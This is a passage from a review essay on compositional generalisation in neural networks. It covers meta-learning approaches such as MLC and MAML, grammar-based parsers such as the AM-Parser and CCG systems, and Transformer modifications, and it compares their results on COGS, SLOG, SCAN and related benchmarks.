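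They also question how new the validation episodes are. Lake and Baroni counted a grammar as new if it matched no training grammar, regardless of the order of the rules. When Woydt and colleagues disregarded the names of the words and colours, 179 of the 200 episodes had a combination of function rules that already occurred in the 100,000 training episodes. A model could do well on these by recognising a memorised combination and working out the new labels. The overlap shows only that memorisation is possible, and higher scores on these 179 episodes than on the other 21 would be more direct evidence of it. The objection also doesn't apply to the grammar that Lake and Baroni used to compare MLC with people, because they kept relabelled versions of it out of training.

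### Repeating once, four times and nine times

All these queries use kinds of rule that MLC had practised. To test it on other kinds, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the study examples so that "fep" repeated its colour a different number of times. The model could learn the new rule only for two to eight repetitions, and its accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times.

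The limits match the training episodes, in which every function returned between two and eight circles. The failure at nine circles could be another case of poor length generalisation, because no training answer was longer than eight, but that doesn't explain the failure at one, where the function just returns the colour it receives. Outside the practised range, the model could not even reproduce the study examples when they were given as queries, although the answers were in its input.

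Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new models on different mixtures of functions. They got the same pattern as before with the original mixture, in which short outputs are more common. When all lengths from 2 to 8 were equally common, the model struggled to generalise at all. Finally, they left out every function with an output of length four. The resulting model did not reliably learn "repeat four times", although it had practised shorter and longer outputs. This is stronger evidence than the failure at nine, because four lies inside the practised range. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people would fill this gap easily, but they did not test anyone.

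### The case for MLC

Lake and Baroni report that their most systematic model also inferred rules it had not practised during meta-learning. They call these results, detailed in the paper's supplement, encouraging. The finding need not conflict with the later failures, because a new rule can still resemble the practised ones, for example by arranging one or two colours into a sequence of familiar length. However, "repeat four times" seems to be such a rule, so the experiment with the missing length suggests that meta-learning does not carry over reliably even to rules that resemble the practised ones.

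A second point in MLC's favour is that people make mistakes too. In Lake and Baroni's experiment, about a fifth of participants' answers departed from the grammar, so perfect consistency is too strict a standard for a model of human behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a person can know a rule and still slip when applying it. To separate knowledge of the rule from such slips, Lake and Baroni trained one version of MLC on correct answers alone, and this is the version that failed on 25 of the 100 queries. The results show that MLC is less systematic than its grammar, but nobody in these studies gave the 100 queries to people, so we don't know how much less systematic it is than a person.

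In *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, Russin, McGrath and colleagues (2024) suggest that people acquire their compositional skill through meta-learning. On this view, slow learning over many years gives the brain a fast way of learning from its current situation, and the fast process can follow rules even if the slow one has no preference for them. The hypothesis predicts that brain mechanisms for working memory and flexible control should also support compositional reasoning, and that children should get better at combining rules as they gain experience. Russin and colleagues cite findings that fit both predictions, though children would also improve with age if the skill simply matured. They add that some innate structure may be necessary to start the process.

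If Russin and colleagues are right, people are systematic because of what they have learned, not because of a symbolic design. Their proposal would still have to explain why nobody's experience leaves them able to understand "John saw Mary" but not "Mary saw John". It also assumes that meta-learning can transfer more broadly than MLC has shown, and they acknowledge that existing meta-training datasets are contrived to produce narrow abilities.

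### From formal languages to English

MLC's weights stay fixed after meta-training, and its vocabulary consists of eight invented words and six colours, so nobody can simply train it further on English. MAML, which Conklin and colleagues adapted, instead produces initial weights from which ordinary training can continue, on new tasks and with new words.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to prepare LSTMs for learning language. They wanted the networks to imitate a Bayesian learner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability (its prior) and revises that probability as data arrive. A good prior allows such a learner to generalise from a few examples, but the calculations become infeasible for something as large as English. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learned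 networks can replace Bayesian models in cases like this.

The training tasks were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One example is the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. McCoy and Griffiths generated languages at random, with simple rules more likely than complex ones. In each episode, the model made trial updates on some strings from one language, and its loss was then measured on other strings from the same language.

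They tested the meta-trained LSTM on 56 languages absent from meta-training. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian model to reach the same score, while the meta-trained LSTM came close to the Bayesian model. They then trained both kinds of LSTM on up to 8.5 million words of English that parents spoke to their children. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

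| English training data | Hidden units | Ordinary LSTM | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| Half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The last row shows the largest improvement among all the combinations of model size and data tested. The full dataset gave almost no improvement, which makes sense if an inductive bias matters most when data are scarce.

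The gains were clearer on nested phrases. McCoy and Griffiths compared "The book on the chair in the room is blue" with the ungrammatical "The book was on the chair in the room is blue", and checked whether the model gave "is blue" a higher probability in the first. They then added more prepositional phrases. The two kinds of LSTM did about equally well with shallow nesting, but the meta-trained one did better with deeper nesting in most of the 12 tests. Without the nesting items, its advantage on one of the test sets shrank to 0.1 percentage points (73.3 against 73.2 per cent).

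This is the best evidence here that practice on one kind of material can help with structure in another, but it is limited because choosing the more likely ending is much easier than writing a complete logical form, as COGS requires. McCoy and Griffiths also found that their method worked less well for Transformers than for LSTMs.

### What the practice on formal languages instils

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) dispute that the LSTMs had learned a preference for simple rules. They built a set of 5,000 formal languages and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If meta-training instilled a preference for simplicity, the first group should have learned new languages better, but there was no real difference between the groups.

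They also meta-trained LSTMs on a single language, changing only its symbols from one episode to the next. Some of these did as well as the LSTMs that had practised on 5,000 languages, or better. What mattered was the computation that the language required. Take these two:

```
AB, ABAB, ABABAB, ...
ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC, ...
```

A network can produce the first language by alternating between two symbols, but for the second it has to keep track of how many As there were. Practice on languages like the first brought little or no benefit, whereas practice on more demanding ones helped with other languages, including simpler ones. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives the network reusable mechanisms such as counters. They support this with the finding that GRUs, a related type of network that cannot learn to count in the same way, did not benefit. They did not look for counters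 inside the trained LSTMs, and they tested only formal languages. On their account, meta-learning helps with an unpractised rule if the rule needs an operation the network has already learned through practice.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the networks learn the rules at all. A Bayesian prior affects learning however long training lasts, whereas MAML only chooses the starting weights, and ordinary training can then move away from them. McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the small training sets. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes with one of the published networks, it increasingly fitted the training strings at the expense of new ones. They found this overfitting in all 56 languages, most clearly where few test strings had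 appeared in training.

They also object that the original score considers only the 25 most frequent strings in a language, many of which are usually in the training data. For the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, the meta-trained LSTM got a perfect score after 1,000 training strings, the longest of which had 16 As. But it put the end of the string in the right place only up to 38 As. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose to 45. The Bayesian model had found the rule and so had no limit. An LSTM can in principle represent this rule exactly, so its design does not explain the failure.

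Going from 16 to 38 is still substantial extrapolation, as one would expect from a useful but inexact counter, so the two critiques are compatible. Neither critique tested English, so the result on nested phrases holds, but its explanation remains uncertain.

### Learning to compose within the input

Learning from examples in the input, as MLC does, is called in-context learning. Large language models can do it too, although their developers train them mainly to predict ordinary text. Russin and colleagues take this as proof that a network can learn to compose in context without specially designed episodes. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, despite having far broader training than MLC.

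A smaller model can get broader practice if its episodes are drawn from many different datasets. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on images from a collection of 30 small datasets covering ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and large animals, and tested it on a domain left out of training. They report that it matched, and in some cases beat, models trained on one large dataset. The subject matter was new, but the task was always to sort an image into one of five classes after seeing five examples of each. The result therefore shows transfer to new content, but not whether a model can learn a new kind of rule.

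Another way is to show the parts of a problem before the whole. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, tested this on arithmetic with small Transformers that they trained from scratch. The model has to work out two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, from examples of a function that combines them:

```
first part:   a^x mod 59
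second part:  b^x mod 59
combined:     b^(a^x) mod 59

with a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3:
2^3 = 8, and 6^8 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 59
```

Some models trained on sequences that showed examples of each part and then of the combined function. Others saw the same kinds of problem, but each sequence contained only one function. Training included every individual value of *a* and *b* but only four-fifths of the pairs. Both kinds of model became accurate on the unseen pairs, but those that saw the parts first made fewer errors and did much better on the first combined problem in a sequence, before seeing any combined example.

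To check how the models did this, Lee and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict the intermediate results of the calculation from the hidden layers. The classifier was accurate for models that had trained with the parts and much less accurate for the others. When the examples of the parts came from the wrong *a* and *b*, the models failed on the combined problems, which confirms that they were using the parts.

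This is a form of compositional generalisation, but only to new pairs of practised numbers within a practised formula. The generalisation also depended on the training sequences. When these contained few examples of the parts and many of the combined function, the models partly learned the combined function directly. Lee and colleagues cite work, including Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), which found that models often use such shortcuts instead of learning how a task is composed.

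## What is gained and lost by building grammar rules into the model?

In meta-learning, the model has to learn how to combine the parts of a sentence, whereas a structured architecture fixes some of that process in advance. The benefit is easiest to see with nesting. Suppose a parser has a rule that attaches a phrase such as "on the table" to a noun phrase and returns another noun phrase. The rule can apply to its own output, so a parser that correctly analyses three nested phrases needs no new data to analyse twelve. If the rule that joins a subject to its verb accepts any noun phrase, the parser also needs no new data for subjects modified in this way.

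The rules give the right meaning only if the parser applies the right ones to the right words. In the systems that researchers have tested on COGS and SLOG, a neural network makes most of those choices, so the benefit depends on how many of them the rules leave to the network.

### From words to a graph

The AM-Parser turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning. Groschwitz, Lindemann and colleagues introduced it in *AMR Dependency Parsing with a Typed Semantic Algebra* (2018). It builds the graph by joining smaller graphs with two operations, Apply and Modify, which give the parser its name. For COGS, the graph's nodes are the things and events in the logical form, and labelled edges show the relations between them.

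Take the sentence "A cake on a plate burned". A neural network first chooses a graph fragment, or supertag, for each word. Some fragments have open slots that other words must fill:

```
word     fragment                       open slots
cake     cake                           none
plate    plate                          none
on       on, with edges to X and Y      X (the noun it modifies), Y (its own noun)
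burned   burn, with a theme edge to Z   Z (the thing that burned)
```

The word "a" contributes nothing to the graph. A second network scores possible links between the words, and from these scores the parser builds a tree that specifies which fragments combine and by which operation. The rest is a fixed calculation:

```
1. Apply:   put "plate" in slot Y of "on"         → on a plate (X still open)
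2. Modify:  attach the result to "cake" at X      → a cake on a plate
3. Apply:   put the modified "cake" in slot Z     → a cake on a plate burned

cake(x1) AND plate(x4) AND cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)
```

The second step is the important one for structural generalisation. A fragment's open slots make up its type, and Modify never changes the type of the word it modifies, so every operation that can apply to "a cake" can also apply to "a cake on a plate". The operations contain the rule that any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase, but the two networks can still learn from the training data that modified nouns tend to be objects.

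### What the rules settle and what they leave open

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues compared the AM-Parser with sequence-to-sequence models, including the pretrained Transformer BART, on COGS. When the training set had 100 examples of each test word, the AM-Parser scored 78 per cent on modified subjects, 100 per cent on deeper nested clauses and 99 per cent on deeper nested prepositional phrases. BART scored 10 per cent on the nested prepositional phrases and close to zero on the other two categories.

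To test whether BART failed only because it could not work out the syntax, Weißenhorn and colleagues gave it the correct syntax tree along with each sentence. Its overall accuracy rose by about three points, but its structural scores stayed low. They also had models predict syntax trees instead of logical forms. BART scored 1, 4 and 8 per cent on the three structural categories, while a neural parser that explicitly builds trees scored 84, 95 and 98. The COGS notation therefore cannot be the whole reason for BART's failure.

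The AM-Parser scored 99 per cent on nested prepositional phrases only after the researchers gave it the distance between words as an extra input. Without that feature, it scored 41 per cent. In "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table", "on the table" could modify either "bottle" or "ball". COGS always attaches it to the nearer noun, but the rules allow both trees because Modify can apply to the same noun any number of times. The network had to select one, and it did so less reliably as the sentences grew longer. Nested clauses did not need the feature, because a verb such as "said" has a single slot for a clause and Apply can fill it only once.

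The AM-Parser was worse at choosing words than at building structure. With the ordinary COGS training set, its average score fell to 78.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points between runs. It still averaged 89.6 per cent on the structural categories, but only 76 per cent on most of the lexical ones, often because it built the right structure and then inserted a related but wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie". A version without pretrained word vectors still averaged 74.6 per cent on the structural categories, so pretraining was not responsible for the structural success.

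### Grammars that the system learns

People designed the AM-Parser's two operations, but other systems learn more of their grammar from data. *Learning Algebraic Recombination for Compositional Generalization* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, LeAR. One component learns to group the words of a sentence into phrases without seeing any syntax trees. Another chooses a semantic operation for each phrase, so LeAR builds the meaning in parallel with the phrases. When Weißenhorn and colleagues re-ran LeAR on the ordinary COGS training set, it scored 98.9 per cent overall and 93 per cent on modified subjects. A parser can therefore do well on structural generalisation without a syntax designed in advance, as long as it has to build its answer in steps that follow the phrases.

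NQG-T5, described by Shaw and colleagues in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), combines a grammar with a neural model. The grammar is extracted from pairs of questions and database queries, and each rule builds a piece of the question and a piece of the query together. For example, one rule might pair "the largest X" with the operation that finds the largest member of X, for any phrase X. A neural parser then chooses among the possible analyses. If the grammar cannot cover a question, the system returns the answer of a separately trained T5. The combination works well because the grammar, where it produces an answer, is often more precise than T5, especially on unfamiliar combinations. But the system generalises no better than T5 on questions the grammar cannot analyse, and it does not fall back on T5 when the grammar produces a wrong answer.

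Noviello and colleagues' system for SCAN, described in an unreviewed preprint, keeps its rules in a separate component. It extracts rewrite rules from example commands and gives each a priority, so that "turn left" comes before "twice". Its Transformer trained on commands with at most two levels, but the system can process deeper ones because each run removes one level and can be repeated. However, the system's high accuracy depends on the quality of the extracted rules, and SCAN has few rules and no exceptions.

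### Results on SLOG

SLOG tests many more structures than COGS, and the structured systems succeed less uniformly on it. Li and colleagues tested the AM-Parser, a Transformer without pretraining, and fine-tuned versions of T5 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 2023. In an unreviewed preprint, *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) added a neural cellular automaton, which learns how to combine words instead of using fixed operations. The table gives percentage accuracy for nine of the 17 categories and for the whole test.

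| SLOG category | AM-Parser | Automaton | T5 | LLaMA | Transformer, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, 5 to 12 deep | 100 | 100 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Centre embedding, 5 to 12 deep | 99.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase on the indirect object | 90.4 | 100 | 53.8 | 71.2 | 42.5 |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 57.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 0 |
| "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
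| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 29.4 | 0 | 98.5 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 41.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 73.5 | 42.4 |
| Questions with modified noun phrases | 55.6 | 41.4 | 36.8 | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 0 | 0 | 24.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| All 17 categories | 70.8 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 27.1 |

The structured systems' clearest advantage is on deeply nested sentences. The AM-Parser was correct on every such sentence whose output was longer than any in training, while every Transformer scored zero on them. This advantage has less practical value than it might appear because, as Li and colleagues note, people rarely nest phrases more than five deep and generally stop at two levels of centre embedding.

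The AM-Parser was unreliable on questions about the object of a verb like "give" or "sell". For "What did Emma sell to Liam?", it produced a graph in which Emma is the thing sold and "what" is the seller. The right supertag for "sell" occurred in training, but the wrong one was much more common. On questions about direct and indirect objects, accuracy varied from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the random seed. The parser's operations can combine the right supertags correctly, but they cannot help the network choose them.

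T5 scored 98.5 per cent on the direct-object questions, but it also produced the direct-object pattern for 94.6 per cent of the indirect-object questions, where that pattern was wrong. Both results may reflect a tendency to produce a pattern that was familiar from training, so the high score is not clear evidence that the unstructured model is better.

The AM-Parser's two zeros also have specific causes. In "What did Ava say that the cat saw?", the link from "saw" to "what" has to cross the main verb, and the version of the parser that did best overall cannot build trees with crossing links. A version without this restriction scored 36 per cent on such questions but did worse on most other categories. For relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", the supertag the parser needed was rare in training. Wei attributes both zeros to the operations themselves, but the unrestricted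 version's score shows that this is wrong for the questions.

The notation also affects the overall comparison. Li and colleagues repeated their tests with a shorter, variable-free notation, in which "A cat slept" becomes sleep(agent=cat). T5's score rose to 72.7 per cent and LLaMA's to 71.3, slightly above the score in the original notation of the AM-Parser, which cannot produce the shorter one. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because the shorter notation gives the same form to "A cat wanted to sleep" and to a sentence in which one cat wanted another cat to sleep. Even so, LLaMA scored 93.4 per cent on prepositional phrases on the subject, so much of the AM-Parser's lead over pretrained models in that category may come from the format. On deep centre embedding, T5 still scored only 7.8 per cent and LLaMA 9.4, and the Transformer without pretraining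 still averaged only 28.7 per cent across all categories.

### A cellular automaton that learns to combine words

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that repeatedly update according to the same local rule. In Wei's system, each content word has a cell, and the rule is a small neural network that takes input only from the cell and its two neighbours. BERT, a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed, supplies a vector for each word. The system replaces this vector with one of 32 codes, which removes most of the information it carries about the rest of the sentence. The cells then update up to 60 times, so information about distant words has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Apart from BERT, the system has about 81,000 parameters.

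At the end, the system reads a grammatical type from each cell. The types come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which records what a word needs and on which side:

```
NP           a noun phrase
S            a sentence
S\NP         needs a noun phrase on its left to make a sentence ("slept")
(S\NP)/NP    needs one on its right, then one on its left ("chased")
```

Only the updates in Wei's system work without hand-written compositional rules, though Wei presents the system as an alternative that requires none. Wei chose a set of 24 types, four of them specifically for the relative clauses and questions in SLOG, and wrote explicit rules for merging them. A program makes the training targets by deriving the types from the correct logical forms and merging them according to these rules, which are also needed to turn the system's predictions back into logical forms. The automaton therefore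 learns to reproduce the results of an existing grammar.

Its score also measures something different, because an answer counts as correct if every predicted type matches the target, whereas the other systems have to produce the right logical form. To check how much this matters, Wei converted the correct types into logical relations and got the right result for 16,987 of the 17,000 test sentences. Skipping this conversion therefore probably adds almost nothing to the score, but the task is still easier because the system never has to write out a long logical form, which Transformers often get wrong.

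The most useful part of the preprint is its analysis of the 41.4 per cent on questions with modified noun phrases. Wei sorted the 1,000 test questions into ten patterns, according to what the question asks about, whether the verb is active or passive, and whether there is a relative clause. The automaton got every question right in six of the patterns and every question wrong in the other four:

| What the question asks about | Example | Questions | Correct |
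|---|---|---|---|
| The subject, active or passive | "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" | 414 | 100% |
| An object of an active verb | "What did the cat on a table see?" | 586 | 0% |

The category contains two kinds of question, so the score of 41.4 per cent only reflects how many there are of each, not that the system partly learned the category. Results were identical across all ten runs in 15 of the 17 categories.

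The split is real, but Wei's explanation for it is less convincing, and its cause is still unknown. A question about the subject leaves the verb's type unchanged, because "cleaned" still has its object on the right. A question about the object moves that object to the front, which changes the verb's type. According to Wei, the automaton fails because the training data contain no such questions. But the SLOG training set, as Li and colleagues describe it, does contain simple object questions such as "What did Emma see?", and Wei used a training set of the same size. Some of the failed questions, including the one in the table, also have a modified subject, and the automaton fails on modified subjects in ordinary statements too.

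The automaton was right on every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modified the indirect object and wrong on every sentence in which one modified the subject. Of the two rules that fit the COGS training data, it seems to have learned the narrower one, that modified nouns come after the verb. This happened even though Li and colleagues had added free-standing noun phrases to the training set. Learning to combine words in small steps is evidently not enough to make a system prefer the more general rule.

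### Left and right

In another unreviewed preprint, on directionality, Wei keeps the CCG types but replaces the automaton with fixed merge rules. A network predicts one of 26 types for each content word, and a standard parsing algorithm combines them using 37 rules. Here is how it analyses "The dog chased the cat beside a car":

```
dog    chased       cat    beside    car
NP     (S\NP)/NP    NP     PP/NP     NP

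beside + car                     → NP\NP   (attaches to a noun phrase on its left)
cat + [beside car]               → NP      the cat is beside the car
chased + [cat beside car]        → S\NP    the cat is what was chased
dog + [chased cat beside car]    → S       the dog is the chaser
```

A noun phrase's role depends on which side of the verb it is on. The AM-Parser's operations do not distinguish left from right, because it was first built for meaning graphs, which do not represent word order. The network therefore has to supply that information through the supertags and links it chooses.

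The next table compares the three structured approaches. DeBERTa is a newer pretrained model that Wei used in place of BERT.

| SLOG category | AM-Parser | Automaton | Directed rules, BERT | Directed rules, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 57.6 | 0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on the subject | 55.8 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" | 0 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
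| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 29.4 | 0 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Nested clauses, 5 to 12 deep | 100 | 100 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| All 17 categories | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

With BERT, the directed parser beat the AM-Parser by an average of 29.9 points on the five categories that put a modifier or a gap in a new position, but trailed it by 31.9 points on the six categories that test depth. Wei argues that this pattern is evidence that direction is the cause, since direction should help with position but not with depth.

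The averages make the pattern look more regular than it is. Almost two-thirds of the gain on position comes from the one category where the AM-Parser scored zero, and without that category the average lead is 13 points. Most of the loss on depth comes from nested clauses. The two parsers also differ in how they are trained, how many types they have and how they assign roles. Wei acknowledges that these differences could matter, and that nobody can test direction separately by removing it from CCG, because all of CCG's types and rules depend on it. Direction is a plausible reason for the better scores on modified subjects, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

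The merge rules work at any depth, but the results on nested clauses show that they depend on correct types. When Wei supplied the correct types, the rules recovered almost every logical form in the test set, so the errors must come from the network that predicts the types. Its success on nested clauses ranged from 0 to 99.6 per cent between runs. The automaton, which uses the same BERT and nearly the same types, got all of these sentences right but failed on every subject with a prepositional phrase. Fixed rules helped the system use a structure in a new position, but they did not make its individual predictions more reliable.

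Replacing BERT with DeBERTa raised the overall score to 90.7 per cent, the highest of the nine pretrained models Wei tried. The other eight scored between 69.8 and 79.9 per cent, and two of the larger models did worse than their smaller versions. A stronger model can therefore correct many of the network's mistakes, but a model's size alone does not predict whether it will. Pretraining may also have exposed any of these models to structures that SLOG withholds.

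### What the rules require

Someone has to ensure that the rules cover the language. For SLOG, Wei added types for relative clauses and questions. The AM-Parser can only use supertags from its training data, although it can change the word inside them. Constructions outside this range get a wrong analysis or none, even if people find them simple.

Training such a parser is also harder than training a sequence-to-sequence model, which needs only sentences and their meanings. The AM-Parser must learn to predict trees of operations, which datasets do not contain. *Normalizing Compositional Structures Across Graphbanks* (2020) describes this as a central challenge. Researchers can try to derive the trees from the graphs, but first they have to decide which word each node belongs to. *Scope-enhanced Compositional Semantic Parsing for DRT* (2024) points out that with the wrong alignment, there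 may be no tree that produces the graph. In *Learning compositional structures for semantic graph parsing* (2021), Groschwitz, Fowlie and Koller developed a training method that does not need annotated trees, and Weißenhorn and colleagues used it for COGS.

Grammar rules also make parsing more computationally demanding. The parser should choose the highest-scoring tree whose types all fit together, but finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every sentence. *Compositional Semantic Parsing Across Graphbanks* (2019) therefore uses an approximate search. The AM-Parser's score of zero on questions with crossing links shows that the choice of search method can also affect generalisation.

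Rules of this kind can also work on ordinary text. The AM-Parser is accurate on several large collections of ordinary text with hand-made meaning graphs. LeAR had not been shown to work on such text when Weißenhorn and colleagues compared the two in 2022, and Wei's parsers cover only the constructions in COGS and SLOG. But a model without such rules, an extended version of BART, held the record on one of these collections in 2022, even though BART failed on the structural categories of COGS. Weißenhorn and colleagues suggest this may be because ordinary text contains a much greater variety of structures than the COGS training set, and a sequence-to-sequence model may need that variety to learn structure at all.

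## Can an ordinary transformer be given a milder preference for structure?

A parser with grammar rules can only handle constructions that its types and operations cover. A general-purpose Transformer has no such limit, so other researchers keep it and change things that influence which rule it learns, such as how it represents word order, how its layers are arranged or which losses it minimises in training. None of these methods includes a grammar for the test sentences, although two need parse trees for some of the training text.

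### Word order, repeated layers and training settings

A Transformer processes the words of a sentence in parallel, so it needs extra information about their order. The original design adds a vector for each word's absolute position, such as "seventh". A relative position encoding supplies the distance between two words instead. Absolute positions can cause a model to stop too early when the correct output is longer than any in training. For example, if no training output has more than 22 actions, the model can learn that every output ends by position 22.

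Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, tested relative positional encodings in Transformers without pretraining. They also tried sharing weights between layers, so the network applies the same layer a fixed number of times. An ordinary Transformer might learn to reverse a list in its second layer but be unable to do it in its third. When the layers share weights, an operation learned once is available at every step.

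The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. PCFG is an artificial dataset of list-editing commands such as "reverse" and "copy". The earlier baseline for long CFQ outputs already used the same weights in every layer.

| Test | Earlier baseline | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Shared layers | Relative and shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, more than 26 actions | 0 | 30 | 72 | 21 | 100 |
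| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66 | 57 | 64 | 77 | 81 |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50 | 65 | unstable | 78 | 85 |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 96 |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| COGS | 35 | 80 | 81 | 78 | 77 |

The two changes together help most with length. For the SCAN result in the table, the training commands had up to 26 actions. With the original limit of 22, the same model scored only 20 per cent. In that version, 80 per cent of the test commands also contain combinations that are missing from the training commands, so a model that handled the extra length but not the new combinations would be expected to score about 20 per cent. Scores on the MCD splits of CFQ, which test new combinations, did not improve either. Scores on PCFG's new combinations did improve, so the benefit is not limited to length.

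On COGS, neither change made much difference, and nearly all of the gain came from training settings. Kim and Linzen had stopped training once the loss on familiar sentences no longer improved. When Csordás and colleagues turned off this early stopping in the original code, accuracy rose from 35 to 65 per cent. Changing the relative size of the word and position vectors also had a large effect, moving the score between 62 and 80 per cent. Every version scored 100 per cent on familiar sentences, so accuracy on those sentences alone gave no basis for choosing between settings. Csordás and colleagues compared the settings on the generalisation set itself, so their best score may be somewhat optimistic.

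Even 81 per cent is no evidence of structural generalisation, because the lexical categories alone could account for it.

### More layers, same number of parameters

Adding layers also gives a network more steps, but it normally adds parameters too, and larger models tend to do better. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of depth from the effect of size. They built Transformers with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and offset each extra layer by narrowing the feed-forward part (which processes each word separately) of all layers. They pretrained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text before fine-tuning it on COGS and other tasks.

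Over five runs, deeper models generalised better on COGS, but the benefit levelled off after four to six layers. Deeper models were also better at predicting ordinary text, which could have explained the gain. To check this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned deeper models from an earlier point in pretraining, when they predicted text only as well as a fully pretrained shallower model. Up to six layers, the deeper models still generalised better, although this check used one run per setting.

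They then split the COGS score by category, again with one run per setting. Depth helped almost only with lexical generalisation, and even the deepest models of the largest size failed systematically on the structural categories. Another task, turning active sentences into passive ones, tests whether the model moves the object or just the second noun it finds. On this task, however, the deepest models beat the shallowest at every size, though accuracy did not rise steadily with depth in the largest models.

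### Parse trees as a training signal

An ordinary Transformer has no explicit record of which phrases in a sentence are complete. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Pushdown Layers*, add one. As the model predicts each word, it also chooses an earlier phrase for the word to join, or leaves it unattached for now. From these choices it works out how deeply each word is nested:

```
words so far        phrases so far             depth of each word
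The dog is          (The dog) is               1 1 0
The dog is happy    ((The dog) (is happy))     2 2 2 2
```

Each depth has its own vector, which the model uses to calculate how much attention to pay to a word. The model can learn to skip the inside of a finished phrase, for example, but is not required to. It learns the attachments from training text that an automatic parser has annotated with trees.

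Murty and colleagues used strings of nested brackets to test whether models can handle deeper nesting than they were trained on. They trained six-layer models on 100,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, then tested them on choosing the right closing bracket in strings nested 15 to 50 deep. An ordinary Transformer chose correctly in 40.6 per cent of cases and one with Pushdown Layers in 68.3 per cent. The ordinary model was also trained to predict attachments, so the gain must come from using the depths in attention. But the Pushdown model still failed on almost a third of the strings, although the rule is the same at every depth.

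Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, leave the architecture unchanged. Their method, TreeReg, adds a second loss during training that depends on how well the model's internal vectors reflect the parse tree. In "He is very happy now", the phrase "is very happy" could split into "is" and "very happy" or into "is very" and "happy". TreeReg gives each split a score and trains the model to score the correct one higher:

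```
independence(i, j) = ‖orth(h[j], h[i−1])‖ + ‖orth(h[j+1], h[j])‖
score(q)           = independence(i, q) + independence(q+1, j)
loss               = log Σ exp(score(q)) − score(correct split)
```

Here h[j] is the model's vector after word j, scaled to length 1, and orth(x, y) is x with its component along y removed. A phrase from word i to word j counts as independent if the vector at its end is nearly perpendicular to both the vector just before the phrase and the one just after it. The sum in the loss covers every place q where the phrase could split. TreeReg affects only some of the attention heads in one layer, and after training the model runs exactly like an ordinary one.

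One of its tests closely resembles the modified-subject cases in COGS. The model turns statements into questions, so "My raven does change" becomes "Does my raven change?". In every training question, the main auxiliary verb is also the first one in the statement, so a model could learn to move either the main auxiliary or the first one. The two rules give different results for "My raven that doesn't sleep does change", where only moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my raven that doesn't sleep change?". Relative clauses on the subject occur in training, but only in statements that the model has to copy.

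With four-layer Transformers and four random seeds, TreeReg raised the share of questions that began with the right verb from 42.1 to 99.6 per cent. A second task was to put verbs into the present tense so that they agreed with their subject rather than the nearest noun. Accuracy on the main verb rose from 47.2 to 90.4 per cent. These are large gains on familiar structures in new positions, though the question score covers only the first word.

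Both methods also improved the grammatical judgements of 16-layer models trained on newspaper text. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The SG suites compare the probabilities a model gives to particular words. For example, the last verb should be less probable in "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted" than in "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated". The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two groups of researchers trained their own baselines, and the Pushdown results are averages over three seeds.

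| Model | BLiMP | SG suites |
|---|---|---|
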